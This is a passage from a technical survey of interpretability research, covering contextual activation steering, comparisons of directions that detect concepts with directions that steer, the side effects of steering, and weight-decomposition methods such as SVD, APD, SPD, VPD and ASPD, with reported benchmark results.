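Most of the steering experiments so far added a direction with the same strength at every token. Hsu and colleagues, including RFM co-developers Beaglehole and Radhakrishnan, instead trained a small vector that sets the strength based on each activation. This improved steering with directions from RFMs, logistic regression and difference of means, but random directions also began to steer well. They therefore tested separately whether directions that steer a model also detect the concept.

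### Learning how strongly to steer

The method, Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), keeps one direction d at each layer and replaces the activation h with

h + (w·h + b)d.

The number w·h + b replaces the steering strength α. If w is zero, every token at that layer gets the same strength, b. Hsu's team call w and b together the sensing vector.

Training has two steps:

1. Extract d at each layer from labelled prompts, typically 200 per task. In a programming task, half of the prompts ask for a solution in C++ and half for one in Python.
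2. Train w and b on ten prompts that don't ask for the behaviour, each paired with a completion that shows it. Here, the prompts name no language and the completions are in C++. Another ten pairs determine when to stop.

The second step leaves the language model and d unchanged, starts with w and b at zero, and minimises

−Σ log P(zₜ | prompt, earlier tokens of the completion, with steering),

where the sum covers every token zₜ of the ten completions. On Qwen2.5-7B, this took under three minutes per task. Searching through 20 fixed strengths took about an hour, because the model had to write answers at each one.

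No fixed vector can steer the product of two entries, h₁h₂, the example concept from the section on recursive feature machines. CLAS can steer it with d = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and b = 0, which makes the strength equal to h₂. At (1, 1), the strength is 1 and the activation becomes (2, 1), so the product rises from 1 to 2. At (1, −1), the strength is −1 and the activation becomes (0, −1), so the product rises from −1 to 0. A fixed strength of 1 would lower the second product to −2.

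Changing the sign of the steering strength within an answer is also useful in practice. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return two edited versions of a text and one exact copy, all in a fixed format. Using one sentiment direction per layer, CLAS made the first version negative and the second positive, and left the copy almost unchanged. A fixed strength could not do this because it pushes the whole answer toward the same sentiment.

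### Results on eleven tasks

The eleven tasks include doing arithmetic step by step, translating into Chinese and French, using elaborate vocabulary, and refusing toxic requests. Each has 50 test prompts, and either GPT-5 mini or an exact-match program scores the answers. The table gives the average score across all tasks, in per cent. The single neuron is the first entry of the residual stream.

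| Direction | Strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Logistic regression | Fixed | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Difference of means | Fixed | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Random | Fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| RFM | Learned | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Logistic regression | Learned | 58.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
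| Difference of means | Learned | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 |
| Random | Learned | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Single neuron | Learned | 47.8 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 |

When each task has a single steering strength, chosen in advance, no extraction method is best on all four models. Difference of means leads on two and logistic regression on the other two, while RFM comes last of the three on every model except the smallest. RFM did better than both in the 512-concept benchmark, but that benchmark kept the best answer from several strengths.

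When the strength is learned, RFM leads or ties on all four models. Its lead over difference of means is 4.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, but under one point on the other two. The RFM averages had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.6 points when retrained with different random seeds, so the two larger leads are probably real and the two smaller ones may be due to chance.

The improvement comes from letting the strength depend on the activation, not from the training loss. When Hsu and colleagues used the same loss to train a fixed strength for each layer, the RFM score on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 54.3, below the 65.1 from searching for a strength. With RFM directions, learning a strength that depends on the activation raised the average score on arithmetic from 42 to 76 but lowered it on elaborate vocabulary from 82 to 77.

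An example from Shafran and Geva helps explain why steering strength should vary between tokens. They gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed it towards answering "green". Pushing at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last token, where the direction was poorly aligned with the answer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, suggest that prompting also works as steering with a different strength at each token.

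Prompting again did about as well as the best steering method. On ten of the eleven tasks, prompting Qwen2.5-7B averaged 86.8%, compared with 86.3% for CLAS. This excludes the task on unsafe requests, which prompting and fine-tuning could barely do. On the same ten tasks, LoRA scored 78.8% and ReFT, which trains a low-rank edit to the activations, scored 76.8%. Both used the same ten completions as CLAS, but CLAS also had the labelled prompts. With 100 completions, CLAS, LoRA and ReFT all scored about 88% across all eleven tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, and both fine-tuning methods beat CLAS on Llama-3.1-8B.

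In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested the method on nine models, using only difference-of-means directions. Learned strengths beat fixed ones on every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. Performance dropped substantially without a penalty that keeps the learned strengths near the best fixed value. When they steered a model towards both a language and a behaviour, strengths trained separately averaged 64.8%, compared with 82.5% for strengths trained together.

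### Random directions and single neurons

On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned strength scored 72.4%, higher than the RFM direction with a fixed strength. On the Llama models, it scored lower than fixed-strength RFM but 24 to 38 points higher than a random direction with a fixed strength.

This is possible because the sensing vector can learn to recognise when to steer the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,097 trainable numbers at each of 32 layers, about 131,000 in all. The direction then only has to affect later layers in some way that training can use. The strength can also take either sign at each layer, whereas a single fixed strength will push the wrong way at about half of the layers if the directions are random.

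Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept it is labeled with. When the steering strength was learned, RFM and random directions both raised the average C++ score by 62 points, even though random directions don't represent C++. On six of the eleven tasks, random directions or single neurons did about as well as RFM directions.

The other tasks did depend on the direction. For elaborate vocabulary, steering with the RFM direction gained 70 points, compared with 7 for a random direction. For first-person summaries, it gained 33, compared with 6. One possible explanation, which Hsu's team did not test, is that the model needs only brief steering at the start of an answer to choose C++ and then continues without it, while an unusual style needs steering at every word.

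Fixing the strength makes the test more demanding. At a fixed strength, the RFM direction raised the C++ score by 57 points and a random direction raised it by 1. But some models still respond to random vectors under this test. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random vectors of the same length made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for each language scored 65.9 on a multilingual maths benchmark, only 3.4 points above random vectors of matching length. A steering score therefore needs a random baseline from the same model, with the strength set in the same way.

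### Fine-tuned directions as detectors

At rank one, LoRA and ReFT each write to the activations along a single direction per layer. Hsu and colleagues tested whether these directions also detect the concept. At each layer, they projected the last token's activation onto the direction, then fitted a linear predictor to that one number using up to 100 labelled prompts. The table shows its accuracy on up to 100 further prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the eleven tasks:

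| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| LoRA | 70.6% | 94.9% |
| ReFT | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| Random | 66.4% | 92.4% |

The fine-tuned (LoRA) directions steered the model well but detected the concept only slightly better than random directions. They were also almost perpendicular to the RFM directions. The average absolute cosine similarity between the two was at most 0.05 on any task and model, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 expected by chance. Even so, models steered with the two kinds of directions behaved similarly on most tasks.

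A random direction does better than the 50% expected from guessing partly because the labels are easy to predict. For most tasks, the label records which of two templates the prompt used, such as one asking for "advanced, complex vocabulary" or one asking for "childlike, simple vocabulary". The two templates probably shift the activation along many directions at once, and a random direction picks up some of that shift. Scores in the best-layer column are also higher because each is the best of 28 attempts. Toxic messages are harder to detect because their labels don't come from templates. On that task, RFM scored 92%, ReFT 86% and LoRA 74% at the best layer.

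The comparison also favours RFM because RFM learned its directions from the same kind of labels that the test uses, and Hsu and colleagues chose its settings to make the readings correlate with those labels. LoRA and ReFT were trained without such labels. The table omits difference of means and logistic regression, so it can't show that RFM detects concepts better than simpler methods trained on the same prompts.

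The test covers only the direction along which each fine-tuning method writes. ReFT and CLAS each also learn a vector that reads from the activations (w in CLAS), and either vector might detect the concept better. A fine-tuned direction can be a good detector if it is trained to detect the concept, as ReFT-r1 was in AxBench.

### Side effects on other tasks

To measure side effects, Hsu and colleagues steered each model towards one task and tested it on all eleven, this time with the right instruction in each prompt. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, after steering towards step-by-step arithmetic or towards refusing toxic requests:

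| Method | Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-70B | Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, learned strength | +1.3 | −5.5 | −11.8 | −30.5 |
| RFM, fixed strength | −1.6 | −14.3 | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Random, learned strength | −11.4 | −12.0 | −8.5 | −10.4 |
| LoRA | −4.7 | −5.1 | −15.4 | −34.0 |
| ReFT | −8.9 | −10.8 | −14.5 | −55.1 |

Random directions steered towards arithmetic about as well as the RFM direction, but the RFM direction did less damage on all four models. Side effects can therefore distinguish directions that steer about equally well. For refusal, however, the RFM direction did more damage than the random one on both models in the table.

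The refusal averages for RFM directions and fine-tuning understate the damage to other tasks because they include the target task, which improved. Excluding the target task, steering Llama-3.1-70B towards refusal with CLAS lowered the average by 37.9 points, and translation fell by 85 points. Some of the losses may be appropriate, such as refusing to summarise adult content, but failing to translate ordinary quotations is not.

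Gurgurov and colleagues found smaller side effects on general knowledge. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with learned strengths and 62.3% with fixed ones. However, in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering settings that passed a few chosen benchmarks still harmed abilities those benchmarks didn't test.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of side effects, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models with difference-of-means directions, and a judge rated every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

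The angle between two directions predicted these effects poorly, with cosine similarity and its variants explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that the effect of steering can change sign when the two traits are swapped. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same both ways, so it cannot predict both effects. Even a direction at right angles to the refusal direction may change how often a model refuses.

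Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how steering would change the activations at a later layer, then applying probes for the other behaviours to the result. Without any steering, this correctly predicted in 68–78% of cases whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Directions that detect a concept can therefore help predict the results of steering when the calculation accounts for the layers in between.

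Side effects also tend to be harmful. *SteeringSafety* (2025) counted 515 harmful and 343 beneficial changes in safety-related behaviours other than the one being steered. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total when weighted by squared size, so they were larger as well as more common.

### When detection and steering diverge

Galeone and colleagues measured an angle of about 83° between a direction that detects the invented place names from the first section and one that produces refusals. They built both directions from the model's output weights for typical opening words, such as "Unfortunately". Across four models, the angle ranged from 78° to 83°. But the difference of means, which also detects the names, was about 83° from the first detecting direction too. Many directions can detect the same concept, which helps explain why the angle didn't predict whether a concept is steerable.

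Detection failed to produce refusals, apparently because of the model's last step. After "What is the capital of Norlandia?", the model put about 99% of its probability on "Nor", the start of the name. Removing the detecting direction from the activation hardly changed this prediction.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated the output-based detecting direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false alarm among 55 questions about real things. The angle may have contributed little to this increase, because in their pilot test every rotation from 0° to 90° produced refusals for 80–90% of invented names. The test on new questions didn't include the unrotated directions.

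Shafran and Geva compared extraction methods by capacity, meaning how much pushing along a direction changes the output overall. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, and linear probes had 38% more. This agrees with the earlier account of filters and patterns, in which directions that detect a concept better are often worse to add. Random directions also have some capacity, which methods can exploit by learning how strongly to steer.

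They also computed which direction would promote a concept most in each context. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept. CLAS adjusts only the steering strength, so it can't adapt to these changes in direction.

Some of the gap between detection and steering may come from weak detectors. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined when models give up an answer, and removed the detecting direction in three of them. The directions had detection scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the direction changed behaviour only in the model with the 0.778 score, where it reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points, although the direction that scored 0.632 also detected the behaviour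 significantly better than chance. Each direction came from a different model, so differences between the models may explain the result instead.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works better on datasets where the activations with and without a behaviour are further apart. But the same vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples, so good separation makes steering more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it.

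The relationship can also differ between layers and models. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), detection accuracy in the speech recogniser Whisper had almost no correlation (0.004) with the benefit of steering at the same layer. Detection of the speaker's gender peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For the speaker's age in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for detection and 12 for steering. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for a steering direction, but steering may work better at another layer.

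## Splitting weight matrices into interpretable components

Nearly all the directions compared so far came from activations. To study how a layer's weights turn its input into its output, researchers split a weight matrix into weight components. Each component is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ. Multiplying it by an activation h gives (v·h)u, so the component reads along the direction v and writes along the direction u.

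If a split of a weight matrix matches the way the model works, a researcher can label each component by the inputs it is needed for, and change the model by deleting or rewriting it. But a matrix can be written as a sum of components in infinitely many ways, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as

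W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The reading directions v are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions u. The layer stretches an activation along each v by a factor of σ, the matching singular value. The reading directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the matrix in the neural feature ansatz. This matrix depends only on the weights, so SVD needs no data or training.

Millidge and Black reported in 2022 that many singular vectors of transformer weights look interpretable, meaning that the tokens each one promotes have something in common. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also describes the directions as often interpretable. *Beyond Components* (2025) used singular directions to separate independent computations within a single attention head or MLP (a layer that processes each token separately). *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes SVD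 of MLP weights as a low-compute alternative to training sparse autoencoders.

The size of a singular value is a poor guide to which directions are worth studying. In vision models, Davis Brown found the top singular direction systematically less interpretable than the rest. In one network, it encoded something like fur texture, which many kinds of animal share. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared the singular values of trained transformers with those of random matrices. Both the smallest and the largest values differed clearly from the random pattern, so training had left structure at both ends of the range.

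SVD also has a more basic limit. The toy layer from the first section had two neurons, which read along (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Its SVD has two components:

½[[1, 2, −1], [−1, −2, 1]] and ½[[1, 0, 1], [1, 0, 1]].

The SVD components add up to the original matrix exactly, but each one writes to both neurons. SVD does not account for the ReLU that follows, which acts on each neuron separately.

Now suppose that W has three rows of length one, 120° apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Then

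WᵀW = [[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]],

which is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so SVD may return any two perpendicular directions. It can't return three, because the plane has only two dimensions. Lengthening the first row slightly breaks the tie, and SVD then gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first matches a row, but the second matches neither of the others. If a network reads concepts from superposition, with more directions than dimensions, SVD therefore can't recover them all.

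### What the data and the ReLU add

Suppose a ReLU follows this matrix and each input lies along one of the three rows. For h = (1, 0), Wh is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0).

We can split W into three components, one for each row. For this input, deleting the second and third components changes Wh to (1, 0, 0), which leaves the ReLU's output the same. The output also stays the same if we delete only one of them or halve both. By symmetry, each of the other inputs also needs just one component. With the SVD components that read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first input needs one component, but the other two need both.

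The rows are therefore a better description of what the layer does, although they cannot be identified from WᵀW alone. In this small example, looking at the individual neurons would have been enough to find them, but a real network may spread one computation over many neurons, so researchers have to search for a way to split the matrix.

### The attribution-based method

Parameter decomposition turns this search into a training problem. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The components should add up to the network's weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The reasoning behind the last requirement is that a network shouldn't need the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue when it processes text about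 something else.

An APD component is larger than a single uvᵀ. It contains a matrix for every layer of the network, so one component can represent a mechanism that spans several layers. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to each output.
2. Keep the components with the highest estimates, add them together, and run the network again with only those weights.
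3. Adjust the components so that this second run gives the same output as the original network.
4. Penalise the difference between the sum of all components and the original weights.
5. Penalise the singular values of the active components, which pushes most of them to zero and so keeps each component's matrices low in rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In the first, Elhage and colleagues' superposition model, APD found one component per feature, which is more components than SVD could have returned. The second network had to compute more non-linear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. In both of these networks, APD recovered a component for each function, with small errors.

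APD was hard to use beyond these examples. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and that APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, a researcher has to choose in advance how many components should be active, which nobody knows for a real model. Gradients can also poorly estimate the effect of removing a component.

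### Removing components at random

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces the large components with rank-one components, each belonging to a single matrix. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns. SPD defines a component's causal importance by whether it can be removed without much effect on the network's output, rather than using gradients to rank components.

For each input, a small trained network assigns every component an importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may keep all, some or none of its strength. The network's output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A penalty on the sum of gᵖ, for some positive power p, pushes importances down, so g should stay high only where the network needs the component.

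Removing components in random combinations is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded ones together. Suppose one component raises the score of a token by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important under the stricter test.

The stricter test also discourages feature splitting. Suppose the matrix has one mechanism for cats, and a decomposition lists it twice, once for cats in poems and once for cats in recipes. If only the copy marked as needed is kept, the output is correct. But random masks will often partly keep the other copy too, so the layer's output is too large.

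Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to find the known mechanisms in all three of APD's test networks and in two harder ones that APD could barely handle. One of the harder networks was the superposition model with an extra matrix in the middle, and the other spread its functions over more layers. Each SPD component belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers appears as several components, which researchers then have to group. Grouping them was easy in these networks because the mechanisms were already known.

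### Searching for the most damaging removals

With thousands of components, random masks are unlikely to include the combination that changes the model's output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the next version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted masks that change the output most, then trains the components so that these masks change it less. It still uses random masks as well.

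VPD also has a new penalty for components that are important too often. A rank-one component can do two unrelated jobs, and Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of components that did one job when the activation pointed along v and another when it pointed the opposite way. If a component has importance 1 at n tokens in a batch, the new penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). For n = 8, this is about 25.4. Splitting the component into two that are each important at four tokens lowers the total to 18.6. If both halves were still needed at all eight tokens, splitting would double the original penalty, so the penalty encourages splits only when the jobs occur on different inputs.

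For the first time, the researchers decomposed a whole language model. They had trained the model themselves, and it was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of the components still in use (2.1%) had some importance at a given token.

The components reproduced the model only approximately. On new text, the original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 when all the components were used. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to 2.95 with only the components marked as needed (those with importance above 0.1). The original model had reached a loss of 2.95 after about 11% of its training, so the components marked as needed leave out much of what it learned later.

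The adversary did much more damage when it had more steps to search. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Setting every weight matrix to zero gave a divergence of 67. The components therefore don't meet the strict requirement that any combination of unneeded ones can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny, meaningless interactions, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

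### What the components explained

Many of the components had clear roles. In one attention layer, a component of the query matrix responded to forms of "to be", and a component of the key matrix responded to "it". A token attends to earlier tokens whose keys match its query, so together these components made the verb in phrases such as "it is" attend to the pronoun. They worked mainly in one head and partly in another, so studying one head at a time would have missed part of the mechanism.

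The adversary helped explain single predictions. After "The princess lost", the original model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a search for the components behind this prediction. Without an adversary, the search kept six. Some carried information about the princess being female to the later token, and the others responded to the verb "lost". These six did not fully explain the prediction. With only them in place, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but partly restoring the most damaging combination of the other components reduced it to below 0.0005.

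A search that had to withstand the adversary kept 150 components, and even then the adversary could lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. The six components were enough to produce "her", but the model's computation also includes many components that make other words less likely. Many studies of circuits in language models look for a small set of parts that reproduces a behaviour, without testing it against an adversary, so they may also be leaving out parts that the model uses.

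The paper also compares VPD with transcoders. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders train on each layer's output. When both methods used the same objective, VPD was no longer better in every case, but it was affected less when the training and testing objectives differed.

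VPD was less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. The number of components it used hardly changed when the number available ranged from half to four times the usual amount, whereas larger transcoders kept dividing their features into narrower ones. This is an advantage, although the experiment covers only one small language model.

Rewriting a component directly tests whether its label describes what it does. The researchers chose a component that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its writing direction to point towards the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA to do the same thing. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed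 both less. The researchers chose emoticons because the model has several components devoted to them, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit this way.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model through selected components. Results improved immediately when the project switched to a single component whose label mentioned only German. Here the label helped in choosing which part of the model to train, a more practical use than explaining individual predictions.

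In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD researchers wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for larger models. They also said the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token. Later in 2026, another group tried VPD on larger models and got poor results.

### Tying each component to an activation feature

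Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that activations can supply the information that the weights lack. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a set of weight components together, with one component per SAE feature:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream near the matrix and keeps about 32 features per token.
2. Each active feature switches on its own component, and all the other components stay off.
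3. The active components process the matrix's input x. Their outputs, (v·x)u, add up to an estimate of Wx.
4. A decoder rebuilds the residual stream from the same features.
5. Training reduces the errors in both the estimate of Wx and the rebuilt residual stream.

To split a matrix into components, VPD relies partly on changes in the model's final output, which every later layer also affects. ASPD compares the components' output with that of the matrix itself, which gives a much more direct signal in a deep model.

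However, ASPD does not require the components to add up to W, so when features overlap, it can describe perfectly what a matrix does to typical inputs without truly splitting its weights. In the example with three rows at 120°, ASPD would have to reproduce Wh before the ReLU. For h = (1, 0), the one active component would have to write (1, −0.5, −0.5), including the negative values that the ReLU later discards. If each component reads along its own row, the three components add up to 1.5W, and no other choice of reading directions makes the sum exactly W. Deleting all three from the matrix would leave −0.5W instead of zero.

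A transcoder for a single matrix has the same form. Each entry in its dictionary reads along an encoder direction and writes along a decoder direction, so Cao and colleagues also treat the transcoder as a set of weight components. A transcoder uses one vector to determine both when a component is active and how strongly it acts, whereas ASPD uses separate vectors. ASPD must also reconstruct the residual stream.

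### The intruder and editing tests

Cao's team compared ASPD, transcoders and VPD on an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They also tested a version of VPD with an added loss for directly reproducing the matrix's output.

The intruder test measures whether the inputs that activate a component have something in common. A judge model receives four passages that activate the component and one that activates a different component, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Each score is based on ten trials for each of 200 components.

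The editing test measures whether deleting components changes one feature without changing others. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and chose a target feature from it. They estimated which components affect that feature most, subtracted between 1 and 50 of them from the matrix, and ran the model on a million tokens. The localisation score is the change in the target feature divided by the total change in all features. If the target changes by 1 and all the other features together change by 19, the score is 0.05. They then divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of random components, so a ratio of 1 means the chosen components did no better than random ones.

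| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 | Intruder, Gemma | Intruder, Qwen | Editing ratio, GPT-2 | Editing ratio, Gemma | Editing ratio, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with added loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

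On the two larger models, VPD's components scored close to chance on the intruder test, and deleting the ones that seemed to affect a feature was no more precise than deleting random ones. VPD's components were also repetitive: in Gemma, two components shared an average of 44% of the distinct tokens on which either was active, compared with 3% for ASPD.

ASPD's advantage over the transcoder is less consistent. It did far better in the intruder test on Gemma, but the two were about level on Qwen, where their margins of error overlap. ASPD's editing ratio on Qwen was much higher, but the localisation scores used to calculate the ratios were almost the same, at 0.053 for ASPD and 0.050 for the transcoder. The ratios differ because deleting randomly chosen components had a less localised effect for ASPD than for the transcoder. With both methods, about 95% of the total change was in features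 other than the target.

A third test measured whether a component's effect on the output matches its label. A judge compared the passages that activate a component with those that activate the output feature it affects most, rating the match from 1 to 3. On Qwen, ASPD scored 0.61 points above random pairs, the transcoder 0.64 and VPD 0.17. ASPD and the transcoder were again about equal, so most of the benefit seems to come from properties they share, such as choosing a few active components per token and training on the matrix's own output.

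VPD's low scores warrant caution for several reasons. The comparison covers only one matrix per model, and ASPD's developers ran it. They used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, although a method with so many losses may need separate tuning for each model. They also counted a component as active whenever its importance was above zero. With the threshold of 0.1 that VPD's developers recommend, VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's. But it reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen, so the threshold doesn't explain the failure there. With both the threshold and the added loss, VPD scored 0.38 and 0.34, which is above chance but well below ASPD.

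VPD's training aims for components that add up to the weights and that can be removed in any combination when an input doesn't need them. Cao and colleagues did not compare the methods on either property, but they did add each requirement to the transcoder. On Qwen, the transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the components had to add up to the weights, and to 0.22 when random combinations of unneeded components had to be removable. These requirements tie components to the real weights, but they seem to make the components harder to interpret, at least with current training methods. Cao and colleagues omitted both from ASPD but think the removal requirement may still be worth having.

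None of these experiments compares weight components with difference of means, probes or RFMs for detecting or steering towards a chosen concept. A reading direction could serve as a detector and a writing direction could be added to activations to steer, but their performance on a benchmark such as AxBench is unknown.

### Following a computation through the weights

Components from different matrices can form a chain if one writes along a direction that another reads. Cao and colleagues score each possible link by multiplying the inner product of the first component's u and the second's v by the first component's average output on tokens where the second is active. A link scores highly only if the directions match and the model uses both components on the same tokens.

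ASPD split all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and a later head uses this information to steer attention away from "John". ASPD found components with these roles, and links between them, without training on the task. Deleting one query component and one key component from the later head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name.

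The decomposition did not clearly separate other parts of the computation. For example, one head had a component for any token that follows a name, rather than one specifically for the token after "John".

The same approach connects activation features to weights. For example, in the seventh layer's MLP, features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox feed a component that responds to those names. That component links to a second component, which is active in news contexts more broadly and writes to features for news, papers and tabloids.

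### Training models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a model whose weights are easier to read, instead of splitting the weights of an existing one. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, and found that the remaining weights formed small, readable circuits. Each weight connects one input to one output, so a model with few nonzero weights has fewer connections to disentangle.

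In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have simple explanations. They set one weight to zero at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those tokens, such as one that checks whether the token is *import* or *from*.

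To test a function, they kept the weight only at tokens where the function was true and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the weight this reversed. They then repeated the test, keeping the weight only where the function was false. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it where the function is true brings the increase down to 0.0001, those tokens account for 90% of the effect. If keeping it where the function is false brings the increase down to 0.0008, those tokens account for 20%. The weight passes because the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. The function must also be false for at least half of all tokens, which rules out vague descriptions.

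| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the function | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The rates cover only non-zero weights. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so comparing them is the most informative. The sparse model's rate was less than twice the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times as high on new text. Most explanations for the dense models had fitted only the passages used to write them. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably.

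One neuron in the code model responded to numbers in general, while several of its nine input weights were more specific, for example to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. Explaining the weights therefore gave a more detailed description than explaining the neuron's activation.

These functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They mostly test a token and its immediate neighbours, so a weight that depends on meaning or on a longer stretch of text would fail even if its role were simple. Drori, who trained the two story models, argued in 2026 that circuits in weight-sparse models may be interpretable without being faithful to how the model works. Almost no weights in Pythia-70M passed, so explaining weights one at a time is not yet a substitute for decomposition in existing models.

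## Steering by adding a direction to the weights

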